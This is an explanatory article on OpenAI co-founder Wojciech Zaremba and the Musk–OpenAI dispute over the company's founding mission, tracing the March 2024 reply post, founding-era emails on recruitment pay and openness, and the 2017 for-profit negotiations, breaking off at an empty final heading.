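# Wojciech Zaremba and the Elon Musk–OpenAI dispute over OpenAI's founding mission

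## What was Zaremba answering when he signed OpenAI's reply to Musk?

Wojciech Zaremba is a computer scientist and a co-founder of OpenAI, the company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT. On 5 March 2024 he and four other founders signed a blog post titled "OpenAI and Elon Musk", OpenAI's public answer to a lawsuit Musk had filed five days earlier. Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, had co-founded OpenAI in 2015 and given it tens of millions of dollars. He argued in the lawsuit that OpenAI had abandoned its founding mission and now worked for the profit of Microsoft, its largest investor.

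Zaremba's co-signers were Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive; Greg Brockman, its president; Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist; and John Schulman, a researcher who, like Zaremba, had been there from the start. Musk had sued Altman and Brockman personally, but not Zaremba.

### OpenAI's founding and its first mission statement

OpenAI began as a charity. Its certificate of incorporation, dated 8 December 2015, required its property to serve only charitable purposes and barred any private person from taking a share of its income or assets. The certificate also included a hedged commitment that OpenAI would "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable". Open-sourcing a technology means publishing its code for anyone to use. Musk (2024), in his *Complaint*, later treated the certificate as written proof of a promise.

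Three days later OpenAI (2015) announced itself as a nonprofit research company. Its goal was to develop AI in the way most likely to benefit everyone, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". It would strongly encourage researchers to publish their work and would share any patents with the world. It also wanted AI to be as broadly and evenly distributed as possible. *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) reproduced the press release that day with this last aim worded "as is possible safely", but the version now on OpenAI's site omits "safely".

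The founding staff had nine members. Sutskever was research director, Brockman was chief technology officer, and the other seven, including Schulman and Zaremba, were research engineers and scientists. Altman and Musk were co-chairs and also donors, along with Brockman, the investors Reid Hoffman and Peter Thiel, and four others. OpenAI said the donors had committed a total of $1 billion, and it expected to spend only a tiny fraction of that in the next few years.

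Zaremba stayed at OpenAI. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI's quiet co-founder steps out*, counts him among the least known of the founders and writes that, over his decade there, he led the early robotics work, then started the team behind the personality of OpenAI's models and what became its reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. In March 2026 he left research for the OpenAI Foundation, as the original nonprofit is now called. Bret Taylor, who chairs the Foundation's board, announced in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* that Zaremba would be Head of AI Resilience, in charge of a grant programme to prepare society for the problems more capable AI will bring. The programme started with children's safety, defence against biological threats, and independent testing of AI models. Fortune (2026) described him at the time as "one of a handful" of co-founders still working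 for OpenAI.

Zaremba now works for the charity whose mission is the subject of the dispute. He also has something of a stake in the outcome, since Taylor attributed the Foundation's new resources, including a $25 billion commitment to AI resilience and curing diseases, to the autumn 2025 restructuring of OpenAI's business.

### Musk's complaint of February 2024

Musk filed his complaint on 29 February 2024 in the San Francisco Superior Court, a California state court. It centred on what he called the "Founding Agreement". He said that he, Altman and Brockman agreed in 2015 that the new laboratory would be a nonprofit developing artificial general intelligence (AGI) for the benefit of humanity, and that it would be open source, holding technology back only for safety reasons and never for commercial ones. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans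 at most economically valuable work.

The exhibits include no signed contract of that name. Musk assembled the agreement from the certificate of incorporation and written exchanges, chiefly an email of June 2015. In that email, Altman proposed that a foundation would own the technology and use it "for the good of the world", and Musk replied, "Agree on all." This is a weak basis for a contract, because the certificate commits OpenAI only to "seek" openness "when applicable", and the lines Musk quoted from Altman's email do not address open source. Musk's case was stronger on what he did in reliance on the founders' assurances. He gave more than $44 million between 2016 and September 2020, paid the rent on the first office, and helped to recruit staff, especially Sutskever.

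Musk listed three breaches:

- OpenAI licensed GPT-4, its most powerful model at the time, exclusively to Microsoft.
- OpenAI kept GPT-4's design and training secret and charged the public to use it.
- OpenAI let Microsoft take a seat on the nonprofit's board. (Elsewhere in the complaint Musk called this an observer seat, which is a good deal less.)

All three date from 2023 or later. Musk did not treat OpenAI's creation of a for-profit arm in 2019 as a breach. He wrote that it was originally meant to fund the nonprofit's mission, and he kept donating after OpenAI announced it.

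The first alleged breach depends on whether GPT-4 was AGI. Microsoft's licence covered only what OpenAI built before reaching AGI, and the nonprofit's board had the power to decide when that had happened. Musk argued that GPT-4 was already AGI, so the licence could not cover it, and that a board remade after the crisis of November 2023 would never admit this. His main evidence was a paper in which Microsoft's own researchers called GPT-4 an early "yet still incomplete" version of AGI, but the word "incomplete" counts against him. He also pointed to GPT-4's high scores on professional exams, but a model can pass the bar exam and still fall far short of doing most economically valuable work.

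Musk brought five legal claims, including breach of contract, promissory estoppel (a court may enforce a promise someone reasonably relied on, even without a contract) and breach of fiduciary duty, here the duty to use his gifts for their intended purpose. He compared himself to someone who donates to a rainforest charity and then finds it has started a logging company. He asked the court to make OpenAI publish its research, to stop it using the nonprofit's assets for the financial benefit of Microsoft or the individual defendants, and to rule that GPT-4 was AGI. Any damages he won would go to charity.

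The defendants were Altman, Brockman and eight OpenAI entities. Zaremba's name does not appear in the complaint's 148 numbered paragraphs. Musk filed a second case in federal court in August 2024, and his new *Complaint* again named only Altman and Brockman as individual defendants. A jury found in May 2026 that he had filed that case too late, according to Wikiwand's *Musk v. Altman*.

### The reply of 5 March 2024

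OpenAI first responded internally. On 1 March, staff received a memo that rejected Musk's lawsuit and suggested it came from his regrets, as Metz (2024) reported in *OpenAI 'categorically disagrees' with Elon Musk's lawsuit against it*. The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman misses the old Elon Musk* identifies the memo's author as Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer. The founders' post followed four days later.

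OpenAI (2024) opened the reply by restating its mission as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, both by building safe and beneficial AGI and by helping to spread its benefits broadly. The reply uses the version of the mission in the 2018 charter and omits the 2015 phrase about freedom from the need for financial return, which was the part of the founding text most useful to Musk.

Under the first of the post's three headings, OpenAI said that building AGI would take far more money than the founders had imagined. Brockman and Altman had planned to raise $100 million in 2015. Musk told them to announce $1 billion and offered to cover whatever others did not provide. In the end, the nonprofit raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from everyone else. Musk's own figure for his gifts is almost the same. OpenAI said that in early 2017 the team estimated that the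 computing power AGI might need would cost billions of dollars a year, which nobody thought a nonprofit could raise.

Under the second heading, OpenAI argued that Musk saw the need for a for-profit company. By this account, he and the others decided to create one in late 2017, and he then asked for majority equity, initial control of the board and to be chief executive. He withheld funding during the talks, and Hoffman covered salaries. The others refused Musk's terms because they thought giving any one person absolute control of OpenAI went against the mission. Musk then proposed a merger with Tesla. He left in late February 2018, saying OpenAI had no chance of success but wishing it well in finding its own way to raise billions.

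Under the last heading, OpenAI argued that it serves the mission by making useful tools widely available, including a free version with hundreds of millions of users. As examples, it said Albania was using OpenAI's tools to speed up its accession to the European Union, and a Rhode Island hospital group was using GPT-4 to simplify surgical consent forms. OpenAI also said Musk had understood all along that the mission did not mean open-sourcing AGI.

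The post has four footnotes, each to an email:

1. Musk's message of late 2015 about announcing $1 billion.
2. An email that Musk forwarded in early February 2018, with a proposal that OpenAI attach itself to Tesla as its "cash cow". Musk called it "exactly right". OpenAI blacked out the original author's name, as the electric-vehicle news site Electrek pointed out.
3. Musk's message of December 2018 that even several hundred million dollars would not be enough.
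4. An exchange in which Sutskever told Musk that it would make sense to become less open as AI came closer, and Musk answered "Yup".

None of the four comes from the negotiations of late 2017. In March 2024, OpenAI published no document to support its most damaging charge against Musk, that he wanted majority ownership and control. It first published messages on that point in its second, longer release that December.

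The post is also a partial answer to the complaint. Musk's three alleged breaches all concern GPT-4 or Microsoft, and the word "Microsoft" does not appear in the post's text. OpenAI replied instead to the story behind the legal claims, in which idealistic founders promised Musk an open nonprofit and then betrayed him. This was reasonable, because if Musk agreed in 2017 that OpenAI needed a for-profit company, it is harder to believe that a binding 2015 agreement ruled one out. But a reader could accept everything in the post and still think the exclusive licence to Microsoft was wrong.

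### What Zaremba's signature shows

OpenAI's reply lists Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever, John Schulman, Sam Altman, Wojciech Zaremba, and OpenAI as authors. By signing it, Zaremba publicly endorsed the whole account, including its claims about what Musk had wanted. His signature does not show whether he drafted any of it or was present for the events it describes.

The text doesn't help answer this, because its "we" refers to different groups in different places. In "We intend to move to dismiss all of Elon's claims", it must mean the defendants, and Zaremba was not one. Where Musk "sent us an email", it means whoever received the email. Elsewhere it means the company. OpenAI names individuals when it attributes particular acts to them, such as Brockman and Altman making the first fundraising plan and Sutskever writing to Musk about openness, but Zaremba's name appears only in the author line.

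Signing the post together did not require the signers to agree about much else. Sutskever had sat on the board that dismissed Altman in November 2023, and less than four months later both men signed the post. Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024. Schulman left in August 2024 and joined Anthropic, a rival AI company.

### What Zaremba has said in his own name

There is little on record from Zaremba himself about the dispute. He commented most directly in a message on X on 2 March 2024, two days after Musk sued and three days before the joint post. Business Insider quoted the message in *OpenAI cofounder says he's sad to witness the 'unnecessary' feud* (2024). "I deeply respect @elonmusk, and I love @sama" (Altman's account), Zaremba wrote. He called the fight sad and unnecessary, said the two men would do better to put their energy into building the future they dreamed of, and wished them both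 peace. He did not say whether OpenAI had kept its promises. His message was also more conciliatory than the joint post he signed, in which OpenAI accused Musk of predicting its failure, starting a competitor and then suing once OpenAI made progress.

The board crisis of November 2023 adds little evidence about Zaremba's views. *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (The Irish Times, 2023) reports that after the directors dismissed Altman, 747 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, so Zaremba probably signed it. When Altman returned, he listed "Wojciech" among the leaders who were ready to run the company without him, in a message that OpenAI published. This shows Altman's opinion of Zaremba, but not what Zaremba thought of the dismissal. In September 2024, three senior colleagues resigned soon after news that Altman might receive equity,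 and Business Insider reported that Zaremba wrote on X about their departures. He has also spoken about OpenAI's history, including in a March 2025 talk, listed by CEO Interviews, on how the founders built it.

Zaremba's fullest statement about the mission is *Resilience in the age of AI*, an essay of 1 June 2026 for the Foundation. He wrote that the early OpenAI team believed that making AI benefit society depended primarily on solving the technical alignment problem, which means getting AI systems to do what people intend. "We now believe", he wrote, that this is only part of what is needed, a point he put more bluntly to Heath as "There is no way to align fire." He added in the essay that society will also need independent research, public infrastructure and coordination across the industry.

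In the essay, Zaremba describes as a founder how thinking about the mission changed, with a focus on safety. He does not discuss whether OpenAI should have kept the two promises Musk sued over, to stay a nonprofit and to publish its models.

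## What do the emails show about recruitment and openness?

Only one of the founding-era emails that became public in 2024 mentions Zaremba, and it is about pay. On 21 February 2016, ten weeks after OpenAI's launch, Brockman asked Musk for advice on what to offer new staff. He listed some salaries for comparison and wrote that "Wojciech" had a verbal offer of about $1.25 million a year from FAIR, Facebook's AI lab, but no written offer. Brockman gave no surname, but Zaremba was the only Wojciech on the founding staff. The online compilation *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* takes the email from the court filings in Musk's lawsuit, not from OpenAI's own posts.

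### Zaremba's offer from Facebook

Brockman wrote that members of the founding team earned a salary of $275,000 plus 0.25% in stock from Y Combinator, the start-up investor that Altman then ran. FAIR offered Zaremba about 4.5 times that salary. Brockman did not say when the offer came, but OpenAI first offered its founding staff $175,000 each and added $100,000 the day after the launch. If FAIR made its offer before that raise, it was offering about seven times OpenAI's salary at the time.

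The stock narrows the gap, though it is hard to say by how much. Brockman's standard offer promised 0.25% of each batch of start-ups that Y Combinator backed while the employee was there. The stake would pay out only if some of the start-ups did well, and Brockman expected employees to wait eight years before they could sell. He therefore took 20% off its value for each year of waiting. He calculated that a 0.12% stake would be worth about $750,000 in eight years, or $125,000 now. At the same rate, 0.25% would be worth about $260,000 now. That brings a founder's package to about $535,000 a year and makes FAIR's offer 2.3 times as large. Without the markdown, the stock would be worth over $1.5 million, and OpenAI's package would be larger than FAIR's. Brockman admitted that the stock was hard to value exactly. FAIR's figure may also have included stock, since he noted that much of another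 Facebook researcher's pay was in stock.

He gave several other figures in the same email:

| Who | Employer | Yearly pay, as Brockman reported it |
|---|---|---|
| Founding team | OpenAI | $275,000 salary plus 0.25% in Y Combinator stock |
| New hires | OpenAI | $175,000 salary plus a $125,000 bonus, in cash or stock |
| "John" (presumably Schulman) | DeepMind, offer | $250,000 in total |
| "Wojciech" | FAIR, verbal offer | About $1.25 million |
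| Andrew Tulloch | Facebook, current pay | $800,000, much of it stock |
| Ian Goodfellow | Google, current pay | $165,000 salary plus $600,000 in stock |

Zaremba's offer from FAIR was the largest on the list. Schulman thought he could easily get DeepMind up to $300,000, so after the raise OpenAI was paying him about what a rival would have. Zaremba gave up far more, if FAIR would have put its offer in writing.

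In Wired's April 2016 feature on OpenAI's founding, Zaremba called the money he was offered "borderline crazy" and said he had offers of two or three times his market value. If FAIR's $1.25 million was one of them, he put his market value at roughly $400,000 to $600,000, about what OpenAI's package was worth with the stock. The offers put him off because he felt the companies wanted to stop OpenAI from getting started at least as much as they wanted him. He said he realised "that OpenAI was the best place to be".

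Zaremba, then a new recruit, told Wired a flattering story, but Brockman's private email supports the part about the money. Wired's reporter added that the offers pushed Zaremba further towards OpenAI's mission. Zaremba does not mention openness or the nonprofit in his quotes.

### Hiring against DeepMind

OpenAI's leaders feared losing their whole team before they had announced it. On the morning of the launch, 11 December 2015, Altman warned Musk that DeepMind, Google's AI lab in London, was about to make "massive counteroffers" to everyone at OpenAI. He wrote that DeepMind's people were already cornering recruits at that week's big AI conference, and proposed raising everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. Musk first asked whether Sutskever had firmly said yes, and offered to call anyone who was wavering. Within the hour, Altman reported that Sutskever had given his word. OpenAI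 made the announcement that afternoon.

Brockman wrote in the February email that, along with the raise, OpenAI had told the founding team it was financially committed to them and had asked each of them to promise personally to ignore all counteroffers. If his account is accurate, Zaremba would have heard the same request as the others.

Musk sent the new team a welcome email at 4:41 that afternoon. He wrote that OpenAI was "outmanned and outgunned by a ridiculous margin" and that nothing mattered more than recruiting the best people. The compilation lists eight recipients, with Altman copied in. The eight were all of the nine founding staff except Zaremba, even though OpenAI had announced him as a founder that day. His absence from the list proves nothing by itself, because the compiler checked the text of every message but warned that the record of who received copies was harder to carry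 over. Musk may also simply have lacked an address for Zaremba or written to him separately.

On 19 February 2016, Musk told Sutskever, Brockman and Altman to "do whatever it takes" to bring in the best people in the world. OpenAI (2024) published the email in its second release, *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*. When Brockman asked on 21 February whether to hold firm on pay, Musk told him to offer more because otherwise "we will get whipped by Deepmind".

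OpenAI could not outbid its competitors for researchers, so it offered them other things, including the chance to publish.

### Sutskever's email on becoming less open

On 2 January 2016 Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, sent Musk a friendly warning. He had seen Musk and others from OpenAI praising open-source AI in interviews, and he wrote that it was no "panacea" for safety and might make the world more dangerous. He linked to *Should AI Be Open?*, a Slate Star Codex blog post. OpenAI blacked out Hassabis's name when it published the exchange in March 2024, but the name is visible in the version from the 2026 court case, which Internal Tech Emails reproduced in *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026).

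Musk forwarded the warning to Altman, Sutskever and Brockman, and Sutskever replied within the hour. He said the blog post was about a "hard takeoff", in which an AI's abilities grow too fast for anyone to respond. He argued that if this happened, and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything would make it easy for someone unscrupulous with enough hardware to build the unsafe kind. He concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it came closer to building AI. He wrote that the "Open" in its name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". Musk answered "Yup" five minutes later.

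In the main text of the March 2024 post, OpenAI ended the quotation there, with an ellipsis. Sutskever had gone on to say, in brackets, that sharing everything was "definitely the right strategy" in the short and possibly the medium term "for recruitment purposes".

OpenAI attached the full email to the post, so it did not hide these words, but readers had to open the attachment to find them. VentureBeat quoted them the day after the post, and GitHub user sdan (2024) included them in a transcript of the attached emails. Fortune (2024) ended its quotation where OpenAI's did.

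In the short version of the email, Sutskever only explains what the founders meant by "open". The missing words add the only reason he gives for sharing research in the meantime, which is that it would help with hiring. The full version isn't all bad for OpenAI, though, because it shows that Sutskever thought sharing everything was the right policy for the time being. He was not proposing that OpenAI claim to be open while keeping its research secret.

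It is less clear how much Musk conceded with his "Yup". Sutskever argued for less openness on safety grounds, and Musk said in his 2024 complaint that the founders had always allowed OpenAI to hold technology back for safety reasons. Musk objected to commercially motivated secrecy, which Sutskever did not discuss. The exchange therefore refutes the claim that OpenAI promised to always publish everything, but not the narrower claim Musk made in court.

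A later email is more awkward for Musk on this point. On 31 January 2018 Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher whom Musk had hired away to Tesla, told him that OpenAI could not seriously compete with Google. If it kept doing research in the open, Karpathy wrote, it might be helping Google "for free", since Google could copy any advance and apply it at scale. This is a competitive reason for secrecy. Musk forwarded the email to Sutskever and Brockman with the comment that Karpathy was "exactly right". Musk then turned to Karpathy's proposal to attach OpenAI to Tesla, so he may not have been endorsing the remark about open research, but he did not object to it.

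### How firm was the promise of openness?

The launch announcement at first gave the public a simpler message, with promises on publishing and patents. Fortune (2015) described the plan as funding research for non-commercial uses. Musk had expressed similar ideas in private. That November, he suggested calling the lab "Freemind" because its digital intelligence would be "freely available to all", according to *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman*, Field's list of trial exhibits for the technology site The Verge.

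Even before the launch, however, Altman and Musk were discussing limits on what OpenAI would release:

- In June 2015 Altman proposed "an ongoing conversation about what work should be open-sourced and what shouldn't". This is in the same email to which Musk replied "Agree on all", and which he later used as his main evidence of a founding agreement.
- In October 2015 Altman suggested a safety board, starting with himself and Musk, to act as a "second key" before OpenAI released anything dangerous.
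- On 20 November 2015 Altman told Musk that the bylaws would require the board's consent to release any technology that might endanger humanity. Musk criticised other parts of the plan in his reply, but not this one.

In March 2016, Brockman drafted an answer to a Wired fact checker who had asked whether OpenAI was giving away all of its research, and sent it to Musk to check that they agreed. He wrote that giving research away was the best approach in the short term, but that later it might be better not to share a potentially dangerous technology immediately. He added that OpenAI would always give away the benefits. Musk replied, "Sounds good."

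In April, Brockman told Wired that OpenAI would produce a lot of open-source code but would also have a lot of material it was not ready to release. Nick Bostrom, an Oxford philosopher who studies the risks of AI, wondered in the same article how OpenAI would differ from Google if it held research back for safety. In May, Brockman told Musk that he planned to reassure Google's policy staff that OpenAI had no objection to proprietary AI and might one day earn revenue itself. Musk replied only to ask who had called from Google. The exchange later became a trial exhibit.

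By January 2018, OpenAI's practice had moved some way from the promise in its 2015 announcement to strongly encourage publishing. Explaining to Musk why OpenAI had few papers at a leading conference, Brockman wrote, "We don't encourage paper writing". This does not quite contradict the promise, because researchers can also publish code and blog posts. Brockman still wanted OpenAI to keep other labs "honest and open" by example.

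Altman sent Musk a draft of OpenAI's charter on 2 April 2018, a week before publishing it. According to the draft, OpenAI was publishing most of its research but expected that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future" and that sharing research on safety, policy and standards would become more important. Musk, who had left the board in February, replied within the hour: "Sounds fine." The published clause gave the public clear notice that OpenAI would become less open, five years before it withheld the design of GPT-4. The stated reason was safety and security, and the charter contains no warning that OpenAI might keep research secret to protect a product.

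### Two readings of the emails

The emails are strong evidence for the reading that Musk always knew openness was provisional. Between 2015 and 2018 he approved four messages that put limits on it, replying "Agree on all", "Yup", "Sounds good" and "Sounds fine". These short replies don't prove that he thought hard about any of the messages, but it would be hard for him to claim that he hadn't been told.

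The other reading is that the founders told recruits and the public one thing and qualified it among themselves. Sutskever's remark about recruitment is the best evidence for this, but Brockman and Musk also saw the public message as a way to hire people. In November 2015 Brockman sent Musk a draft of the announcement and said it was most important that it appeal to the researchers they wanted. Musk went further on 8 December, when he and Altman were rewriting the opening paragraphs. "The whole point of this release is to attract top talent", he wrote, above a draft in which OpenAI would spread AI technology "as broadly as possible".

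The founders soon disclosed the limits, which weakens this second reading. The certificate of incorporation committed OpenAI to open source only "when applicable", and Wired published Brockman's caveats within five months of the launch. The link Sutskever drew between sharing research and hiring stayed private until 2024. The two readings can also both be true. Musk knew about the limits and helped write the message that left them vague, so a researcher who joined because of that message would have a stronger complaint than Musk does.

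Zaremba might have been such a researcher, but none of the released emails shows what anyone told him about openness before he joined. The closest evidence is the template Brockman was sending to recruits in November 2015. It covers salary, stock, health insurance, holidays and visas, and lists a confidentiality agreement among the papers to sign. It does not mention open source, but it includes paid conference trips for staff presenting the lab's work, which implies that they would publish some of it.

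Altman also planned for the researchers' employment contracts to mention the board's power over dangerous releases. The emails do not show whether the final contracts included this clause. If they did, Zaremba had written notice from the start that OpenAI might withhold some of its work.

Sutskever sent his January 2016 email only to Musk, Altman and Brockman. In 2024 OpenAI attached it to the post that Zaremba signed, to support the claim that the mission had never implied open-sourcing AGI. Zaremba endorsed that claim by signing, but the emails don't show whether he had understood the mission that way when he turned Facebook down.

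## Who wanted a for-profit OpenAI, and on what terms?

When Zaremba signed the March 2024 post, he also endorsed its claim that "we and Elon" decided in late 2017 to create a for-profit company. OpenAI's longer release that December dated the agreement to summer 2017, which fits the emails much better. In July 2017, Musk, Brockman and Sutskever agreed that the nonprofit might no longer be the right structure, and in September Musk had a new company registered. But they never settled who would control it, and by 22 September everyone involved was talking about carrying on as a nonprofit.

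### The $1 billion pledge

Musk had doubts about a pure nonprofit before OpenAI existed. On 20 November 2015 Altman proposed a nonprofit whose researchers would also receive Y Combinator stock. Musk replied that this muddied their incentives and that it was "probably better to have a standard C corp with a parallel nonprofit", meaning an ordinary company with shareholders alongside a charity. He didn't press the point, and on 8 December he sent Altman a draft announcement that described OpenAI as a nonprofit and included the line "the goal and the structure are right".

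Between those two emails, Musk proposed announcing $1 billion in funding and pledged to cover whatever other donors did not. "This is real", he added. OpenAI received about $133.2 million in donations from 2016 to 2020, according to its motion for summary judgment, a request to decide Musk's claims without a trial (OpenAI, 2025). Covering the rest would have cost Musk nearly $870 million. But he had set no deadline, and OpenAI had said at the launch that it would need only a tiny fraction of the money in the next few years.

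Estimates of how much Musk gave vary. His lawyer put it at about $45 million, Fortune (2025) reported, which roughly matches the March 2024 post. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who heard the federal case, put it at about $38 million in January 2026, according to FindLaw's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*. She counted payments of $5 million a quarter in 2016 and 2017, plus $12.7 million in office rent up to September 2020.

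In the post, OpenAI compared Musk's gifts with more than $90 million from everyone else. This makes him look like a minority donor, which he was in the end, but probably not in 2017. That November, he complained to Brockman that he was supplying 70% of the cash and that other donors named on OpenAI's website had not paid. Brockman recorded this in notes that OpenAI published in *The truth Elon left out* (2026). If Musk's figure was right, the others had given less than $20 million by then, and most of their $90 million came later.

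### The agreement of summer 2017

On 12 July 2017 Sutskever sent Musk and Brockman an email headed "The business of building AGI". He wanted to expand OpenAI from 600 GPUs, the chips used for training AI, to 5,000 as soon as possible. He put the cost at no more than $12 million for the hardware and $5–6 million to run it for the next year. He also wanted to increase the staff from 55 to 200 by January 2020. Spending on hardware would have to rise exponentially, but he believed AGI could be built with less than $10 billion of hardware in total.

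This only partly supports the March 2024 post, in which OpenAI said its team had realised in 2017 that it would need billions of dollars a year. Sutskever's $10 billion was a total, and his request for the coming year was less than the $20 million a year Musk was then giving. In the released emails, the phrase "billions per year" first appears in one Musk wrote in December 2018.

Still, the founders could see that donations would not cover the later years. On 13 July, after a meeting with Musk, Brockman texted Shivon Zilis, who worked for Musk and acted as his go-between with OpenAI. He wrote that Musk thought a nonprofit had definitely been right early on but might not be right now. Brockman said he and Sutskever agreed. Musk had not given up on donations, since the same message mentioned that he was about to ask someone for one. A week later, Sutskever listed "Designing the for-profit structure"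 among OpenAI's next tasks in an update to Musk.

On 21 July Musk forwarded an article about China's AI plans and suggested it was "another reason to change course". Brockman proposed keeping the nonprofit until the end of 2017, starting a for-profit for research and hardware in 2018, and later turning OpenAI into a government project. Musk replied that he had "a tentative game plan". On 11 August OpenAI's software beat a leading professional at the video game Dota 2, and Musk told the others it was "time to make the next step for OpenAI".

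Musk was more explicit in a phone call that September. According to the notes OpenAI published, he said they had to work out how to move from a nonprofit to an "essentially philanthropic endeavor" that would be a "B-corp or C-corp or something". The founders used "B-corp" to mean a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that also commits to a public purpose. Musk's lawyers quoted only the words about philanthropy in a court filing, and omitting the rest of the sentence changes its meaning considerably.

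OpenAI overstated its case in reply. It said Musk had agreed to the exact structure OpenAI has today, in which a nonprofit controls a public benefit corporation. But on the call, Musk said only that the nonprofit "should still exist in some form". Nobody said the nonprofit would be in charge, and Sutskever preferred a new company bound directly to the mission.

### Musk's terms

On 28 August Zilis sent Musk a summary of what his co-founders Brockman and Sutskever wanted. Their one firm condition was that nobody should have absolute control of AGI if OpenAI created it. Zilis thought they would accept Musk having nearly full control for two or three years if he worked on OpenAI for five to ten hours a week. She also thought they would settle for stakes only slightly larger than a tenth of his. Musk replied seven minutes later: "This is very annoying. Please encourage them to go start a company."

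The talks continued anyway. In the March 2024 post, OpenAI said Musk wanted three things, and the evidence for them varies:

- **Majority equity.** A text of 4 September described Musk as "fairly non-negotiable" on owning 50–60%. OpenAI attributed it to Zilis in the December 2024 post, but it reads as Brockman's answer to her questions, and *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* lists him as the author.
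- **Initial control.** Musk wrote on 13 September that he "would unequivocally have initial control of the company, but this will change quickly". When OpenAI quoted this line in the main text of the December post, it left out the last five words. Musk expected the board to grow to 12 and probably 16 members, with himself appointing four. He called 25% influence his minimum.
- **The title of chief executive.** No released email from Musk asks for it. The evidence is a letter in which Sutskever and Brockman reminded him that he had insisted on it while also saying he hated being a chief executive. Musk did not dispute this in his reply.

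OpenAI also said in the December post that Musk had told his co-founders he needed $80 billion for a city on Mars. In 2026 it added that he had talked about his children controlling AGI in a discussion of who would succeed him. Brockman testified at the trial that Musk supported a for-profit arm and wanted complete control of it, Piedmont Exedra reported. Musk's email about the board supports Brockman's account for the company's early years, but it does not show that Musk planned to keep control permanently, which is what his co-founders feared.

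Meanwhile, Musk told Jared Birchall, his wealth manager, to set up a public benefit corporation called Open Artificial Intelligence Technologies, Inc., which was registered on 15 September 2017. This is the strongest evidence for OpenAI's account, because it shows Musk acting on the plan. It is also a reason to doubt that he saw a for-profit OpenAI as a betrayal in itself. Gonzalez Rogers noted in March 2025 that some evidence implied Musk had himself considered converting OpenAI into a for-profit, according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*.

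### "Honest Thoughts" and the end of the talks

Five days after the registration, Sutskever sent Musk and Altman an email titled "Honest Thoughts", which he and Brockman had both signed. They said they wanted to work with Musk so much that they would give up equity and personal control. But the proposed structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", and they worried that he would not let go of it. They wrote that Musk feared Hassabis might create an "AGI dictatorship", so it made no sense to build a company in which Musk could become a dictator himself.

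OpenAI quoted these passages prominently in December 2024. It published the whole email, but gave less prominence to the part addressed to Altman. In that part, Sutskever and Brockman told Altman they had not been able to fully trust his judgement. They said they didn't understand why he, too, cared so much about being chief executive, and that his reasons kept changing. They asked him, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?" They also criticised themselves for letting the prospect of financial return drive their decisions.

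They ended by asking all four to meet that day. Musk replied nine minutes after the email arrived. "Guys, I've had enough", he wrote. They could "either go do something on your own or continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit", and he would stop funding OpenAI until they firmly committed to staying. At 3:08 he added that he was not pressing them to accept the earlier terms, which were "no longer on the table". Altman wrote the next morning that he remained "enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!" (These are the times in the court exhibits. OpenAI's copy gives 2:17 for all three replies.)

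OpenAI later summarised this as "We rejected Elon's terms". Sutskever and Brockman did object to the central term, but they asked to keep talking, and Musk ended the discussion.

Musk's reply also helps his case. He gave his co-founders the choice to leave or continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit, and over the next two days they chose the nonprofit. On 22 September Zilis told him that Brockman and Sutskever wanted to continue with the nonprofit and knew they would have to guarantee that they would not leave to do something else. That evening she reported that Altman was "great with keeping non-profit", though he had lost a lot of trust in the other two and was taking ten days away to think. Brockman and Sutskever believed they could raise hundreds of millions in donations, while Altman was confident only of tens of millions.

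### Brockman's journal

In its March 2024 post, OpenAI explained the refusal of Musk's terms entirely by the mission. The strongest evidence against that account is Brockman's private notes from 2017, which Musk's lawyers obtained for the lawsuit and call a diary. In September, while considering the terms, Brockman wrote, "This is the only chance we have to get out from Elon." He was also thinking about his own money. He then asked himself, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?", and he wrote that accepting the terms would ruin "the economics".

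The most disputed entry is from 6 November. By OpenAI's account, Musk had asked Brockman and Sutskever in October to commit to the nonprofit by giving him two more board seats, promising not to quit for some time and agreeing not to poach staff. They had not accepted. After breakfast with Sutskever on 6 November, Brockman wrote that "we truly want the b-corp". He then considered what to tell Musk:

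> cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit

If they were running a B-corp three months later, he explained, "then it was a lie".

Marc Toberoff, a lawyer for Musk, said there was substantial evidence that OpenAI's leaders had given Musk "knowingly false assurances", according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*. OpenAI responded by publishing more of the entry. In the next lines, Brockman decided they should instead tell Musk that they had concerns and wanted to see how fundraising went. This helps OpenAI's case because it shows him trying not to make a promise he might break.

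But later in the entry Brockman wrote that "the true answer is that we want him out". He predicted that if they went for-profit, Musk could "correctly" say that they had not been honest about wanting to do it without him. When they met Musk, they told him they wanted to get more results and raise money within the nonprofit. That was true, but it left out what they preferred. OpenAI says their preference was no secret because they had discussed a B-corp with Zilis. But by OpenAI's own account, they had asked her about a B-corp *with* Musk.

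Brockman also wrote that it would be "wrong to steal the non-profit from him [Musk]" by converting it to a B-corp without him, and called this "pretty morally bankrupt". Musk's theme at the trial was similar. He told the jury, "It's not OK to steal a charity", as OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported.

Brockman testified that he, Altman and Sutskever had discussed removing Musk from the board. He said that he and Sutskever decided against it because it felt wrong personally, although it seemed right for the mission. Lopatto, who covered the trial for The Verge, connected this testimony with the line about stealing the nonprofit. The testimony explains part of the line, and Brockman also wrote in the entry that Sutskever felt they "morally should not be kicking elon out". But Brockman was writing about converting the nonprofit as well as removing Musk.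 A few days later, under the heading "our plan", he wrote that "it would be nice to be making the billions" and that maybe they should "flip to a for profit".

### The Tesla proposal and Musk's exit

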